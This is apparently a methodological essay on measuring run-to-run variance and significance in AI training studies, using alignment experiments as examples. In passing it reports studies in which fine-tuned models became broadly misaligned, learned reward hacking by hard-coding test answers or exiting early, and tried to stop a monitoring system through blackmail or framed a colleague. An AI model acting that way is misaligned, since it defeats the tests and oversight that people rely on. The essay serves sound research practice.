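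The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds acted independently in each model, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five only one time in 16. Perhaps each seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, and one order happened to cause more misalignment. Five models are too few to tell, but the possibility is a reason to use different seeds for different models.

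The spread between runs measured with one set of questions does not apply to another set. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that reported misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring threshold. The original eight questions gave a rate of 20%, while a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. They also found that models with similar overall rates could differ widely across eight kinds of misbehaviour, so the overall rate may stay steady while the rates of particular kinds change.

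### Evidence from pretraining

Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining, and those that do usually work with small models. *PolyPythias* found that accuracy was broadly consistent across the ten runs at each model size. It checked for outliers on the four tests where every model beat guessing, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. The two runs it flagged were both at 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs in which the training loss spiked.

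The loss spikes make it convincing that these two runs failed. Two bad runs among ten inflate the standard deviation so much that, if they are equally bad, neither can lie more than about two standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags outliers by that distance can easily miss both. Two failures in ten runs is again a rough estimate, compatible with a true failure rate between 3% and 56%.

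Later work at larger sizes is less reassuring. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and reports that changing the initial weights or data order can shift benchmark accuracy by 2% to 4%. That is at least as large as the typical difference between the architectures being compared, which is often about 2%. Similar noise would look minor in *PolyPythias*, where the differences between model sizes are much larger.

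Averaging over many tests also hides the noise in each one. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of cleaning web text for pretraining and ran five seeds on each of two versions of the corpus. The main score, an average over 22 tasks, had standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036, or about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. The average would vary by that much if each task varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. An alignment score built from one or two behaviours does not get this reduction in noise.

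The runs in *PolyPythias* had nearly equal accuracy but often got different questions right. Agreement between two runs' answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at around 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How much of the spread comes from the test set

That disagreement can itself make scores vary. Suppose every run has the same true accuracy, but each gets a different selection of the borderline questions right. Their scores would be equal on an unlimited test but would differ on a finite one, which by chance includes more of the questions that some runs get right.

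In a 2023 paper first titled *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan argued that this explains most of the variation between runs of standard image classifiers. He trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so their lead on the first half was mostly luck.

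To put a number on this, he compared the observed variance with what it would be if each run's errors on different images were independent. For a test of n items,

true variance between runs = n / (n − 1) × (variance of the test score − sum of the item variances / n²)

Here an item's variance measures how inconsistently the runs answer that item. The runs' scores on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would produce 0.145. The remaining variance implies that the runs' true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. About 95% of the variance in scores therefore came from using a finite test set.

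In such a case a larger test set reduces the noise and takes far less compute than more runs. A researcher still cannot ignore the spread, because two single runs compared on the same 10,000 images differ by chance with the full standard deviation of 0.149 points per run. A test that used 0.033 instead would produce many false positives.

The argument also fails when fine-tuning is unstable or training is short, as is often the case in alignment research. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a sentence-matching task, the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. With 4 passes through the CIFAR-10 data instead of 64, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, close to the observed 0.56.

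The same check shows that the test's small size cannot explain the Greek result. With 1,000 equally weighted questions, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, even if every answer were a coin toss. The study's unequal weights raise this limit slightly, but it stays far below 4.4. Many answers must have changed in the same direction together, as they would with the shift from "true" to "unknown".

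The gender-bias scores in *PolyPythias* are harder to interpret because they varied widely between seeds. *PolyPythias* attributes this to poor benchmarks, some of them very small, rather than real differences in bias. Splitting each test in half would help to check this. If the same seeds scored as more biased on both halves, the differences would be real, at least for questions of that kind.

### From stable capabilities to stable alignment

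Most of the evidence is against inferring that a pipeline has stable alignment because its capabilities are stable, even though capability scores are easier to obtain for many seeds.

Capability can level off while alignment is still changing. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and looked for the last one without a significant rise in misalignment. By that checkpoint, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In DeepSeek-V3.1 with the first seed, task performance reached 93% by step 8 with almost no misalignment, and the full effect of 3.06 points appeared over the next 32 steps. The timing also varied between seeds, with the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B coming at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A study that stopped both runs between those steps could have found one aligned model and one misaligned model with similar coding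 ability.

Alignment tests also tend to use prompts unlike the training data, and Jordan found that identical runs differed more when the test data was unlike the training data. Across 1,000 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points, over seven times as much, on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Image recognition is very different from refusing harmful requests, but the example shows that runs with similar accuracy on familiar data won't always have similar accuracy on other data.

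By contrast, alignment seems to have followed training loss quite closely in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. The largest gap within such a pair shrank steadily as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that much of it was evaluation noise. However, they varied schedules, not seeds, and training loss on harmful advice measures what the model absorbed more directly than a general capability score does.

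The Greek study shows the reverse pattern, with unstable accuracy and a completely stable language of reasoning. The variation in one kind of score can't be used to estimate the variation in the other, so the repeated runs have to be scored on the alignment measure that the planned study will use.

### Cheap substitutes for repeated runs

When several full runs aren't feasible, the last checkpoints of a single run can be used to estimate noise without any extra training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this by training 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the variation between the final checkpoints of one run correlated with the variation from initial weights (R² = 0.82), the variation from data order (R² = 0.86) and the checkpoint-to-checkpoint variation over a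 whole run (R² = 0.95).

These correlations across benchmarks mean that a benchmark whose score fluctuates more late in training also tends to vary more between seeds. The two kinds of noise can still differ in size, because the R² would be 1 even if seeds caused exactly three times as much variation as checkpoints on every benchmark. Heineman and colleagues also averaged the last 20 checkpoints of each run before comparing seeds, so their seed figures leave out most of the checkpoint noise in a single final score.

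Late checkpoints are therefore useful for choosing between benchmarks but a poor basis for an error bar. They share the same initial weights and data order, so if a run has failed, its late checkpoints will probably all score low and look stable. If the learning rate falls to zero, the last checkpoints will be nearly identical however much separate runs differ. Checkpoints can also overstate the variation between runs. In emergent misalignment, for example, the behaviour may still be increasing when training ends, and the checkpoints then differ because of that trend. *Signal and Noise* covers only capability benchmarks, and nobody has shown that the correlation holds for alignment scores.

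A second option is to measure the spread on a smaller model. Yu and colleagues repeated runs only at 400 million parameters, their smallest size, and gave cost as the reason. At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, where they trained each model once, their method beat the best alternative by about 0.012, a little over twice the standard deviation of the difference between two identical runs at 400 million. If the spread were twice as large in the bigger models, the gap would be only a little over one standard deviation, which could easily arise by chance.

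Small models give the most misleading estimates of how much runs differ when they don't show the behaviour at all. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, so repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model might vary very little because almost none become misaligned. Instability can also appear only in larger models. *PolyPythias* found no outliers, by its own rule, among its 40 runs below 410 million parameters.

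The third substitute is to pool the spread within several arms. Each arm contributes its own squared deviations:

pooled variance = sum over arms of (runs − 1) × (variance within the arm) / sum over arms of (runs − 1)

Pooling the two corpora of Yu and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 0.0037, with a 95% interval from 0.0025 to 0.0071. The first corpus alone would give an upper limit of 0.011. Pooling helps most when each arm has very few runs. The upper limit is 32 times the estimate for a single pair of runs, but only 2.5 times for five pairs pooled.

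The five models in the emergent misalignment table make five such pairs. Half of each squared difference is the variance within that pair, and the square root of the average variance gives a pooled standard deviation of 0.66 points for the effect, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.6. This estimate assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful because the second seed was higher every time. It also assumes that every model has the same spread, but the spread looks unequal, at 0.96 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the largest effect, and 0.13 for Qwen3-235B. If so, the pooled figure is too small for DeepSeek-V3.1 and too large for Qwen3-235B.

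Unequal spread is a particular risk for alignment measures because many of them have a floor. If baseline models almost never misbehave, their scores can hardly vary. If an intervention raises the misbehavior rate to 20%, scores can vary much more between runs, and a standard deviation measured only on the baseline won't reflect that. A researcher who has the compute for a few extra runs should repeat at least one treated condition as well.

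## The smallest p-value a given number of runs can produce

An error bar from three runs depends on a very uncertain estimate of the standard deviation and on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. A researcher can avoid both by shuffling the arm labels and counting how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large as the real one. But there are only a few ways to label a few runs, which limits how low the p-value can go, however large the effect. The researcher can calculate this limit before training anything.

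### One treated run among the baselines

Suppose there are m baseline runs and one treated run, and a higher score means more misalignment. Let b be the number of baseline runs that score at least as high as the treated run. If the intervention does nothing, all m + 1 runs are exchangeable, and the treated run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It comes first with probability 1/(m + 1), first or second with probability 2/(m + 1), and so on. The probability of ranking at least as high as it did is therefore

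p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

With one treated run and three baseline runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. To reach 0.05, the treated run has to beat all of 19 baseline runs.

This is a Monte Carlo test, which ranks an observed result among draws generated under the null hypothesis. In most fields a draw is a quick simulation, so generating 19 of them is trivial, but here each draw is a full training run.

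It is tempting to report b/m instead, the share of baseline runs that matched or beat the treated one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is a mistake. The fraction b/m is an unbiased estimate of how often a new baseline run would score that high, but it ignores the error in that estimate. It equals zero whenever the treated run comes first, and with three baseline runs that happens a quarter of the time by luck. At a threshold α, the false-positive rate is

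(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down to a whole number. At the 5% threshold, b/m gives a false positive 25% of the time with 3 baseline runs, 17% with 5 and 9% with 10. The rate is correct at 19, but at 20 it jumps to 9.5%, because second place then also counts as significant.

Adding 1 to both b and m counts the treated run, which under the null hypothesis is one more draw from the same distribution. The p-value then can't be zero. Phipson and Smyth wrote for geneticists, who often test thousands of genes at once. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes and no real differences, b/m would give about 30 p-values of exactly zero, and those would stay significant after any correction for multiple tests.

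### Counting the ways to label two arms

With several treated runs, the researcher can compare the arms' average scores and use a permutation test. A labelling is one way of choosing which runs to call treated. For arms of n₁ and n₂ runs, the number of labellings is

(n₁ + n₂)! / (n₁! × n₂!)

Six runs, three treated and three baseline, can be labelled in 720 / (6 × 6) = 20 ways. The researcher calculates the difference between the treated and baseline means under each labelling. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, whose difference is at least as large as the real difference.

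Suppose the treated runs score 31, 34 and 36 and the baseline runs score 27, 29 and 30. No other labelling gives as large a difference, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If the best baseline run had scored 32 instead of 30, swapping its label with that of the treated run that scored 31 would give a larger difference, and p would be 2/20 = 0.10.

Both p-values are one-sided because they count only differences in the direction the researcher predicted before seeing the results. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction. When the arms are the same size, swapping every label turns a difference of +5 into −5, so each labelling has an equally extreme opposite and the smallest two-sided p-value is twice the smallest one-sided p-value. When the arms differ in size, the labels can't be swapped this way, and the two minimums are the same.

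| Treated v baseline runs | Labellings | One-sided minimum | Two-sided minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 v 10 | 11 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1 v 19 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 v 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 2 v 10 | 66 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 3 v 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 3 v 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 3 v 10 | 286 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| 4 v 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 4 v 5 | 126 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
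| 5 v 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 0.0079 |

For unequal arms, the two-sided column assumes the test ranks labellings by the absolute difference in means. A study reaches this minimum only if no labelling gives a larger difference in the opposite direction, which a big enough effect ensures. Some researchers double the one-sided p-value instead, which would raise the two-sided minimum for 4 v 5 to 0.016.

With three runs per arm, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is exactly 0.05, so the result can be significant only if the threshold includes 0.05 itself. A two-sided test needs at least seven runs, split 3 v 4, to reach 0.05. Adding an eighth run to make 4 v 4 doesn't lower the smallest two-sided p-value, and neither does adding a tenth run to 4 v 5, but in both cases the extra run makes the estimated difference more precise.

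For a fixed total number of runs, equal arms give the most labellings. Twenty runs split 10 v 10 have 184,756 labellings, compared with 20 when the split is 1 v 19. But if a lab already has ten baseline runs that are exchangeable with new ones, each extra treated run greatly lowers the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.091 with one treated run, 0.015 with two and 0.0035 with three.

### Designs that allow fewer labellings

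Some studies train runs in matched pairs, each pairing a baseline run with a treated run that shares, for example, its data order. The researcher can then swap labels only within a pair, which reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so n pairs have 2ⁿ combinations of signs.

| Matched pairs | Sign combinations | One-sided minimum | Two-sided minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
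| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |

Pairing can reduce the noise in the comparison, but it raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. With ten runs, the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.0079 for two separate arms of five and 0.063 for five pairs. Schreiber and Goldstein had two pairs for each model in their study of emergent misalignment, so even a one-sided sign-flip test on a single model's runs could not have given a p-value below 0.25.

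The same restriction applies when runs come from different set-ups. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* had one old run and two new ones in each arm. If the set-up affects the score, the researcher should shuffle the arm labels of the two old runs separately from those of the four new ones. That leaves 2 × 6 = 12 labellings instead of 20, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083.

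Ties raise the minimum further. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI code-review pipelines on eight test cases, running each pipeline three times per case. One pipeline found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14 of 24. Treating the attempts as independent gave a p-value of 0.017. But repeated attempts at the same case tend to succeed or fail together, so Kwon recalculated the p-value by flipping the sign of the difference between the pipelines for each whole case. The first pipeline did better on five cases and tied on the other three. Flipping the sign of a tie changes nothing, so only five cases counted and the p-value was 2/32 = 0.0625, the lowest possible for five cases.

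Kwon's units were test cases, but the same thing can happen with training runs if the behaviour is rare. If neither run in a pair misbehaves, that pair adds nothing to the test.

Researchers also can't use whichever subset of the labellings is convenient. Hemerik and Goeman (2017), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, show that the allowed shuffles have to form a group, so doing any two in a row must also give an allowed shuffle. Swaps within pairs meet this condition, but "balanced" shuffles, which exchange exactly half of each arm, do not and can produce too many false positives.

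For example, suppose the real labelling in a 4 v 4 study gives the third-largest difference of all 70 labellings, for a one-sided p-value of 3/70 = 0.043. Suppose also that the two labellings with larger differences each swap only one run from each arm. The 36 balanced shuffles swap two runs from each arm, so they exclude both. The real labelling then ranks first among itself and the 36 shuffles, and the p-value falls to 1/37 = 0.027.

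### Ten thousand shuffles of the same ten runs

Statistical software often shuffles the labels at random many times instead of listing every labelling, which can make a small study look as though it has more data than it does. A 5 v 5 study has 252 labellings, so 10,000 random shuffles use each one about 40 times. The p-value settles near the one a complete list would give, which is at least 1/252, or about 0.0040, for a one-sided test.

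Random shuffling also adds noise to the p-value. In the 3 v 3 example with complete separation, about 500 of 10,000 shuffles would reproduce the real labelling, so the p-value would be slightly above or below 0.05 depending on the random numbers. Using too few shuffles also raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. Phipson and Smyth calculate that if 100 random shuffles of a 5 v 5 study find nothing as extreme as the real difference, the exact one-sided p-value is 0.0080, twice the minimum from the full list. The simple formula (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is now the number of shuffles, gives a slightly conservative 0.0099. With so few runs, a computer can list every labelling almost instantly, so there is no reason to sample them.

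In larger datasets, the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. Across 75 groups of prompts, the insecure version pushed one model further towards misaligned answers. The p-value was 0.0001, which Nadaf correctly describes as the smallest value a test with 10,000 shuffles can produce, not an estimate. The 75 groups allow far more than 10,000 sign combinations, so more shuffles could have given a smaller p-value. However, this p-value accounts only for variation between prompts in one model, not between training runs.

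Readers can use this minimum to quickly check published results. A study with four runs per arm can't get a permutation p-value below 0.014 by shuffling runs, so if it reports 0.0001, it must have shuffled something else.

### Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking runs

Jose and Stastny's study has enough runs for a permutation test and reports the details needed to check that test. They asked whether training a model on documents that approve of reward hacking would prevent it from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to hack.

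The base model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The RL stage used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described two ways to cheat, which were ending the program before the tests ran and writing the expected answers directly into the code. Training lasted 24 steps and started from either the ordinary model or the model trained on the documents. In each setting, some arms learned to hack with no remedy, some had an inoculation prompt, and a control arm trained on a repaired environment where the cheats did not work. Each arm had five RL runs when training started from the ordinary model and four when it started from the document-trained model.

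Every finished model received a misalignment score, the average of ten numbers between 0 and 1. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model through 101 scenarios, with another model rating its behaviour. The ninth was the rate at which the model tried to stop a new monitoring system, for instance by blackmail, and the tenth was the rate at which it framed a colleague for a financial violation. Each rate was measured on 100 samples.

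The 95% error bars in the main chart come from a bootstrap that pools the scenario scores of all the runs in an arm. With four runs and 101 scenarios, this treats about 400 scores as separate observations. Jose and Stastny point out that the bars can therefore understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they reduce each run to one score and show every run as a dot.

The appendix also computes new error bars by resampling those run scores. These use the right unit but are still too narrow because a bootstrap, unlike the permutation test, is inaccurate with so few values. For four normally distributed scores, a 95% interval made this way contains the true mean only about 80% of the time.

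The four document-trained reward hackers scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five ordinary reward hackers between 0.25 and 0.36. The ranges do not overlap, and the exact two-sided p-value was 0.008. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so this is 1/126, the lowest p-value the test could return. The comparison with reward hackers trained under an inoculation prompt also gave 0.008. Without the monitoring test, the two p-values were 0.016 (2/126) and 0.024 (3/126).

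A two-sided test was the right choice. The documents were meant to reduce misalignment, but the runs trained on them were the four most misaligned of the nine. A one-sided test for a reduction would have given a p-value of 1.

Since 0.008 is the smallest p-value possible here, it indicates little about the size of the effect. A gap ten times as wide would have given the same p-value. The closest scores from the two arms differed by only about 0.01, so a slightly different score in one run could have raised the p-value to 0.016. That would not have changed the conclusion at the 5% level, because p stays below 0.05 as long as no more than six of the 126 labellings, including the real one, are at least as extreme as the real one.

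The p-values without the monitoring test are more informative about what happened during RL. Training on the documents raised the rate of misbehaviour on that test from about 0 to about 0.9 before RL began. The test is one of ten components of the overall score, so this increase alone added about 0.09 to the score. Without that test, the document-trained model scored 0.298 before RL and the ordinary model scored 0.265. After learning to hack, they averaged 0.432 and 0.298. The gap grew from 0.033 to 0.134, so about a quarter of the final gap was present before RL.

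The permutation test compares only the final scores, so it cannot separate the earlier shift from the later one. If the four runs shared one document-trained model, the test also covers only the randomness of RL. Within those limits, there is good evidence that this model ended up more misaligned. Kwon's result lost significance when the unit of analysis changed, while Jose and Stastny's main comparisons remained significant.

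### A reachable p-value can still be unlikely

A test's power depends on both the smallest p-value it can produce and how often the runs fall into an order that gives a significant result. To reach p ≤ 0.05 in a one-sided 3 v 3 test, every treated run has to beat every baseline run. A two-sided 4 v 4 test also requires the arms to separate completely, because its second-smallest p-value is 4/70 = 0.057.

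The table shows how often three designs give p ≤ 0.05 when scores are normally distributed and equally variable in both arms.

| True effect, in run-to-run standard deviations | 3 v 3, one-sided | 4 v 4, two-sided | 1 v 19, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.9% | 5% |
| 1 | 26% | 14% | 23% |
| 2 | 62% | 49% | 56% |
| 3 | 89% | 83% | 85% |

If the run-to-run standard deviation is 4 points, all three designs usually miss an effect of 4 points. The 4 v 4 design has a smaller minimum p-value than the 3 v 3 design but less power in these tests, because complete separation is harder with eight runs than with six. A one-sided 4 v 4 test would count any of the three most extreme labellings as significant. The 1 v 19 design uses more than three times as many runs as the 3 v 3 design and still has slightly less power, because its treated score depends on a single run and extra baseline runs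 can't average out the noise in that run.

Power can be low even when an effect is very large, if the effect doesn't appear in every treated run. Suppose each treated run has an 80% chance of becoming severely misaligned, and all other runs score exactly zero. With four runs per arm, a two-sided test is significant only if all four treated runs become misaligned, so its power is 41%. Three out of four would give p = 10/70 = 0.14, however severe the misalignment. With five runs per arm, four misaligned runs are enough, because 12 of the 252 labellings are then as extreme as the real one, giving p = 0.048. This raises the power to 74%.

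Matched pairs can have the same problem. If a researcher counts only which run in each pair scored higher, eight wins in eight pairs give a two-sided p-value of 0.0078, but seven wins and one loss give 0.070. For 80% power, the treated run would need about a 97% chance of winning each pair.

### Power lost with few Monte Carlo draws

With one treated run, the researcher compares it with the baseline runs in place of the unknown null distribution. Statisticians have studied the resulting loss of power since the 1960s, usually for computer simulations.

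*Barnard's Monte Carlo Tests* (Marriott, 1979) calls this a "blurred" threshold, meaning that the same result may or may not be judged significant. Suppose a treated run scores two standard deviations above the baseline mean. If baseline scores are normally distributed, only 2.3% of baseline runs would score that high, so a test using the full distribution would call the result significant. But with 19 baseline runs, the treated run would beat all of them only 65% of the time.

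The average loss of power is smaller than this suggests. If the intervention raises the expected score by two standard deviations, a one-sided 5% test that used the exact baseline distribution would have 64% power. With 19 baseline runs, the power is 56%, and with 39 it is 60%. Doubling the number of baseline runs roughly halves the loss.

Davidson and MacKinnon (2001), in *Bootstrap Tests*, found the same pattern in simulations, with larger losses at stricter thresholds, where fewer of the possible rankings count as significant. In their worst case at the 1% level, using 99 draws reduced a test's power from 62% to 50%. They estimate that keeping the loss to about one percentage point takes around 399 draws at the 5% level and 1,499 at the 1% level. It is easy to simulate that many draws, but infeasible to produce them when each one requires a full training run.

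A general bound comes from Jockel (1986), in *Finite Sample Properties and Asymptotic Efficiency of Monte Carlo Tests*. In a simplified form, the share of power lost is at most

√((1 − α) / (2πα(m + 1)))

At the 5% level with 19 baseline runs, this bound allows a loss of up to 39% of the original power. The loss in the example was 13%, and Davidson and MacKinnon also found the bound much too pessimistic in their simulations.

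*Monte Carlo test under general conditions* (Silva and Assunção) shows that adding baseline runs cannot raise power until the total number of runs, including the treated one, reaches the next multiple of 1/α. At the 5% level, the treated run must rank first against either 19 or 38 baseline runs, and beating 38 is harder. In the example above, power falls from 56% with 19 baselines to 45% with 38. It recovers to 60% with 39, because second place is then enough for significance. If a lab has compute for 30 baseline runs and keeps a 5% threshold, it would do better to train 19 and use the remaining compute for more treated runs.

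Even increasing the number of runs in steps of 20 is certain to raise the test's power only under some conditions. Hope proved in 1968 that power rises with each step if higher scores always count as stronger evidence for an effect, as Silva and Assunção recount. Jockel proved the same result under a weaker condition on how the test's power changes with its threshold.

An intervention with a consistent but moderate effect can violate both conditions. Suppose every treated run is exactly at the 94th percentile of the baseline distribution. With unlimited baseline runs, the p-value would always be 0.06, which is not significant. With 19 baseline runs, the treated run would exceed all of them 31% of the time. *Power of the Sequential Monte Carlo Test* (Silva, Assunção and Costa, 2009) gives a similar case for tests that can stop early, in which raising the limit on the number of draws adds no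 power.

### What a significant result rejects

Phipson and Smyth state the null hypothesis of these tests as all the scores being independent and coming from the same distribution. This is stronger than equal averages, because it means the intervention doesn't change the average, the spread, or how often runs fail. A significant result is evidence against this whole hypothesis, so a change in spread can contribute to it even when the average stays the same.

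Suppose misalignment scores are normally distributed, and an intervention triples their run-to-run standard deviation without changing their average. A one-sided 3 v 3 test then gives p ≤ 0.05 in 7.0% of studies instead of 5%, a two-sided 4 v 4 test in 4.9% instead of 2.9%, and a one-sided 1 v 19 test in 27% instead of 5%.

When the arms are the same size, erratic runs tend to fall on both sides of the steady ones, so the arms seldom separate completely. But a single erratic run often falls beyond all 19 steady ones. As the spread grows without limit, the rate approaches 12.5% for the first two designs and 50% for 1 v 19. Designs that compare one or two new runs with many old baselines are therefore the most prone to this error.

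The intervention changed the distribution, so the null hypothesis was false and rejecting it was correct. The mistake would be to conclude that the intervention makes models more misaligned on average. A developer might still want to avoid a training method that sometimes produces very misaligned models, but that is a different finding and needs a different remedy.

A researcher can test for a change in spread by shuffling the labels in the same way and comparing the arms' standard deviations instead of their means. The number of labellings stays the same, but the test has little power when each arm has few runs. With four runs per arm and normally distributed scores, even a standard F-test, which compares two variances, would detect a tripled standard deviation only about half the time.

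In Jose and Stastny's study, the scores had a range of 0.18 in the document-trained arm and 0.11 in the other. For normally distributed scores, these ranges correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.09 and 0.05, a ratio that could easily arise by chance with four and five runs. Even if the difference in spread is real, it is unlikely to explain the significant result, because the arms are nearly equal in size and all four document-trained runs scored above all five others.

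## Testing with one to three runs per arm by adding assumptions

With three runs per arm, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however much the arms differ. A t test can, because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. It divides the difference between the arms' mean scores by a standard error estimated from the spread within the arms.

In the earlier example, the treated runs scored 31, 34 and 36, and the baseline runs scored 27, 29 and 30. The means differ by 5.0 points. The variances within the arms are 6.33 and 2.33, which average 4.33, so the pooled standard deviation is 2.08 points.

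t = 5.0 / (2.08 × √(1/3 + 1/3)) = 2.94

If the intervention does nothing and both arms have the same spread, this ratio follows a t distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent deviations used to estimate the spread. Each arm contributes its number of runs minus one, for a total of 4 here. The two-sided p-value is 0.042. If every treated run had scored 10 points higher, t would be 8.8 and p would be 0.0009, while the permutation p-value would still be 0.10.

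The lower p-value comes from assuming that scores are normally distributed. Six scores are too few to estimate how often a pipeline produces a run four standard deviations from its mean, so the test takes that frequency from the normal curve. The t distribution accounts for error in the estimated standard deviation, but not for scores that aren't normally distributed.

A low p-value from a t test can also be due to chance. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two reinforcement learning algorithms that perform equally well on a simulated running task, using five seeds for each. Welch's t test, which allows the arms to have different spreads, still gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero. A valid test makes this mistake one time in 20, so the example doesn't discredit the t test. The bootstrap result doesn't independently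 confirm the t test, because both use the same ten runs.

### One treated run against a few baselines

A single treated run gives no information about the spread in its own arm, so the test has to take the spread from the baselines:

t = (x − mean) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

x is the treated run's score, n is the number of baseline runs, and the mean and standard deviation s come from those baselines. The 1 under the square root accounts for variation in the treated run, and the 1/n accounts for error in the baseline mean. The test has n − 1 degrees of freedom.

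Neuropsychologists use this formula to compare one brain-damaged patient with a few healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, trace it to a 1981 biology text by Sokal and Rohlf and credit Crawford and Howell with popularising it in 1998. With so few controls, the gap has to be very large for a two-sided p-value of 0.05:

| Baseline runs | t needed | Gap needed, in multiples of s | Gap needed if s = 4 points |
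|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 15.6 | 62 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | 5.0 | 20 points |
| 4 | 3.18 | 3.6 | 14 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.0 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.4 | 9.5 points |

The third baseline run cuts the required gap by two thirds, almost entirely because it improves the estimate of s. Power is still low with three baselines. An effect of three true standard deviations reaches significance 32% of the time, and 80% power requires an effect of 6.5 true standard deviations.

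A common shortcut is to treat s as the exact standard deviation and call any gap above 1.96s significant. Rittmo and McIntosh explain that this goes wrong because a small sample underestimates the spread more often than it overestimates it. With three baselines, the shortcut produces a false positive 23% of the time.

The wrong t test can give even more false positives than the shortcut. In *Single case research in neuropsychology*, Crawford and Garthwaite examined five t tests that researchers had used to compare one case with controls. Three were the same test in different forms, and that test had this problem. The one-sample t test, for example, divides the gap by s/√n, which ignores the treated run's own variation. With ten baselines, it gives a false positive about half the time.

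The formula also assumes that treated runs vary as much as baseline runs. If the intervention triples the standard deviation but doesn't change the average, the test with one treated run and three baselines gives p below 0.05 in 25% of studies. A t test with three runs in each arm gives p below 0.05 in only 7.5%, because the treated runs then contribute to the estimate of the standard deviation.

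Welch's test is the usual way to handle unequal spreads, but it needs more data than most training studies have. *Empirical partially Bayes two sample testing* (Ling, Hong and Ignatiadis, 2025) simulated 5,000 simultaneous comparisons, with three observations in one arm and three to nine in the other, and aimed to keep false discoveries to 10% of all discoveries. The ordinary t test exceeded that limit once the larger arm had four observations, and Welch's test exceeded it once that arm had five. The Behrens–Fisher test, which is more cautious, stayed within the limit but detected almost nothing. Correcting for 5,000 comparisons relies on very small p-values, where approximate tests like these tend to be least accurate, so the errors should be smaller for a single test at the 5% level.

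### When scores fall into two clusters

In the Greek fine-tuning study, runs occasionally seemed to fail, scoring about 8 points lower than the rest. Suppose a third of runs fail this way, and scores within each cluster, failed or successful, have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Three baselines will all land in the same cluster a third of the time. When they do, the estimate of s is about 0.1, and a treated run from the other cluster appears to be dozens of standard deviations away.

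In this case, the t test with three baselines gives a false positive about 13% of the time when there is no effect. The rate is 24% with two baselines and falls to about 5% with five. The p-values in these false positives can be extremely small, so a stricter threshold gives little protection.

Clusters can also make a test miss a real effect. With the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, a treated run would have to score above about 96 or below about 52 to differ significantly from the study's three runs.

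Smaller departures from the normal curve can also raise the false-positive rate. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* found that heavy tails alone did little harm to Crawford and Howell's test with small control groups. When the scores were also skewed, the test's false-positive rate reached 9.96% in the 2006 simulations, against a nominal 5%, and the shortcut's reached 14.31%.

### Resampling three runs

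The bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it works only if the observed scores represent the whole distribution reasonably well.

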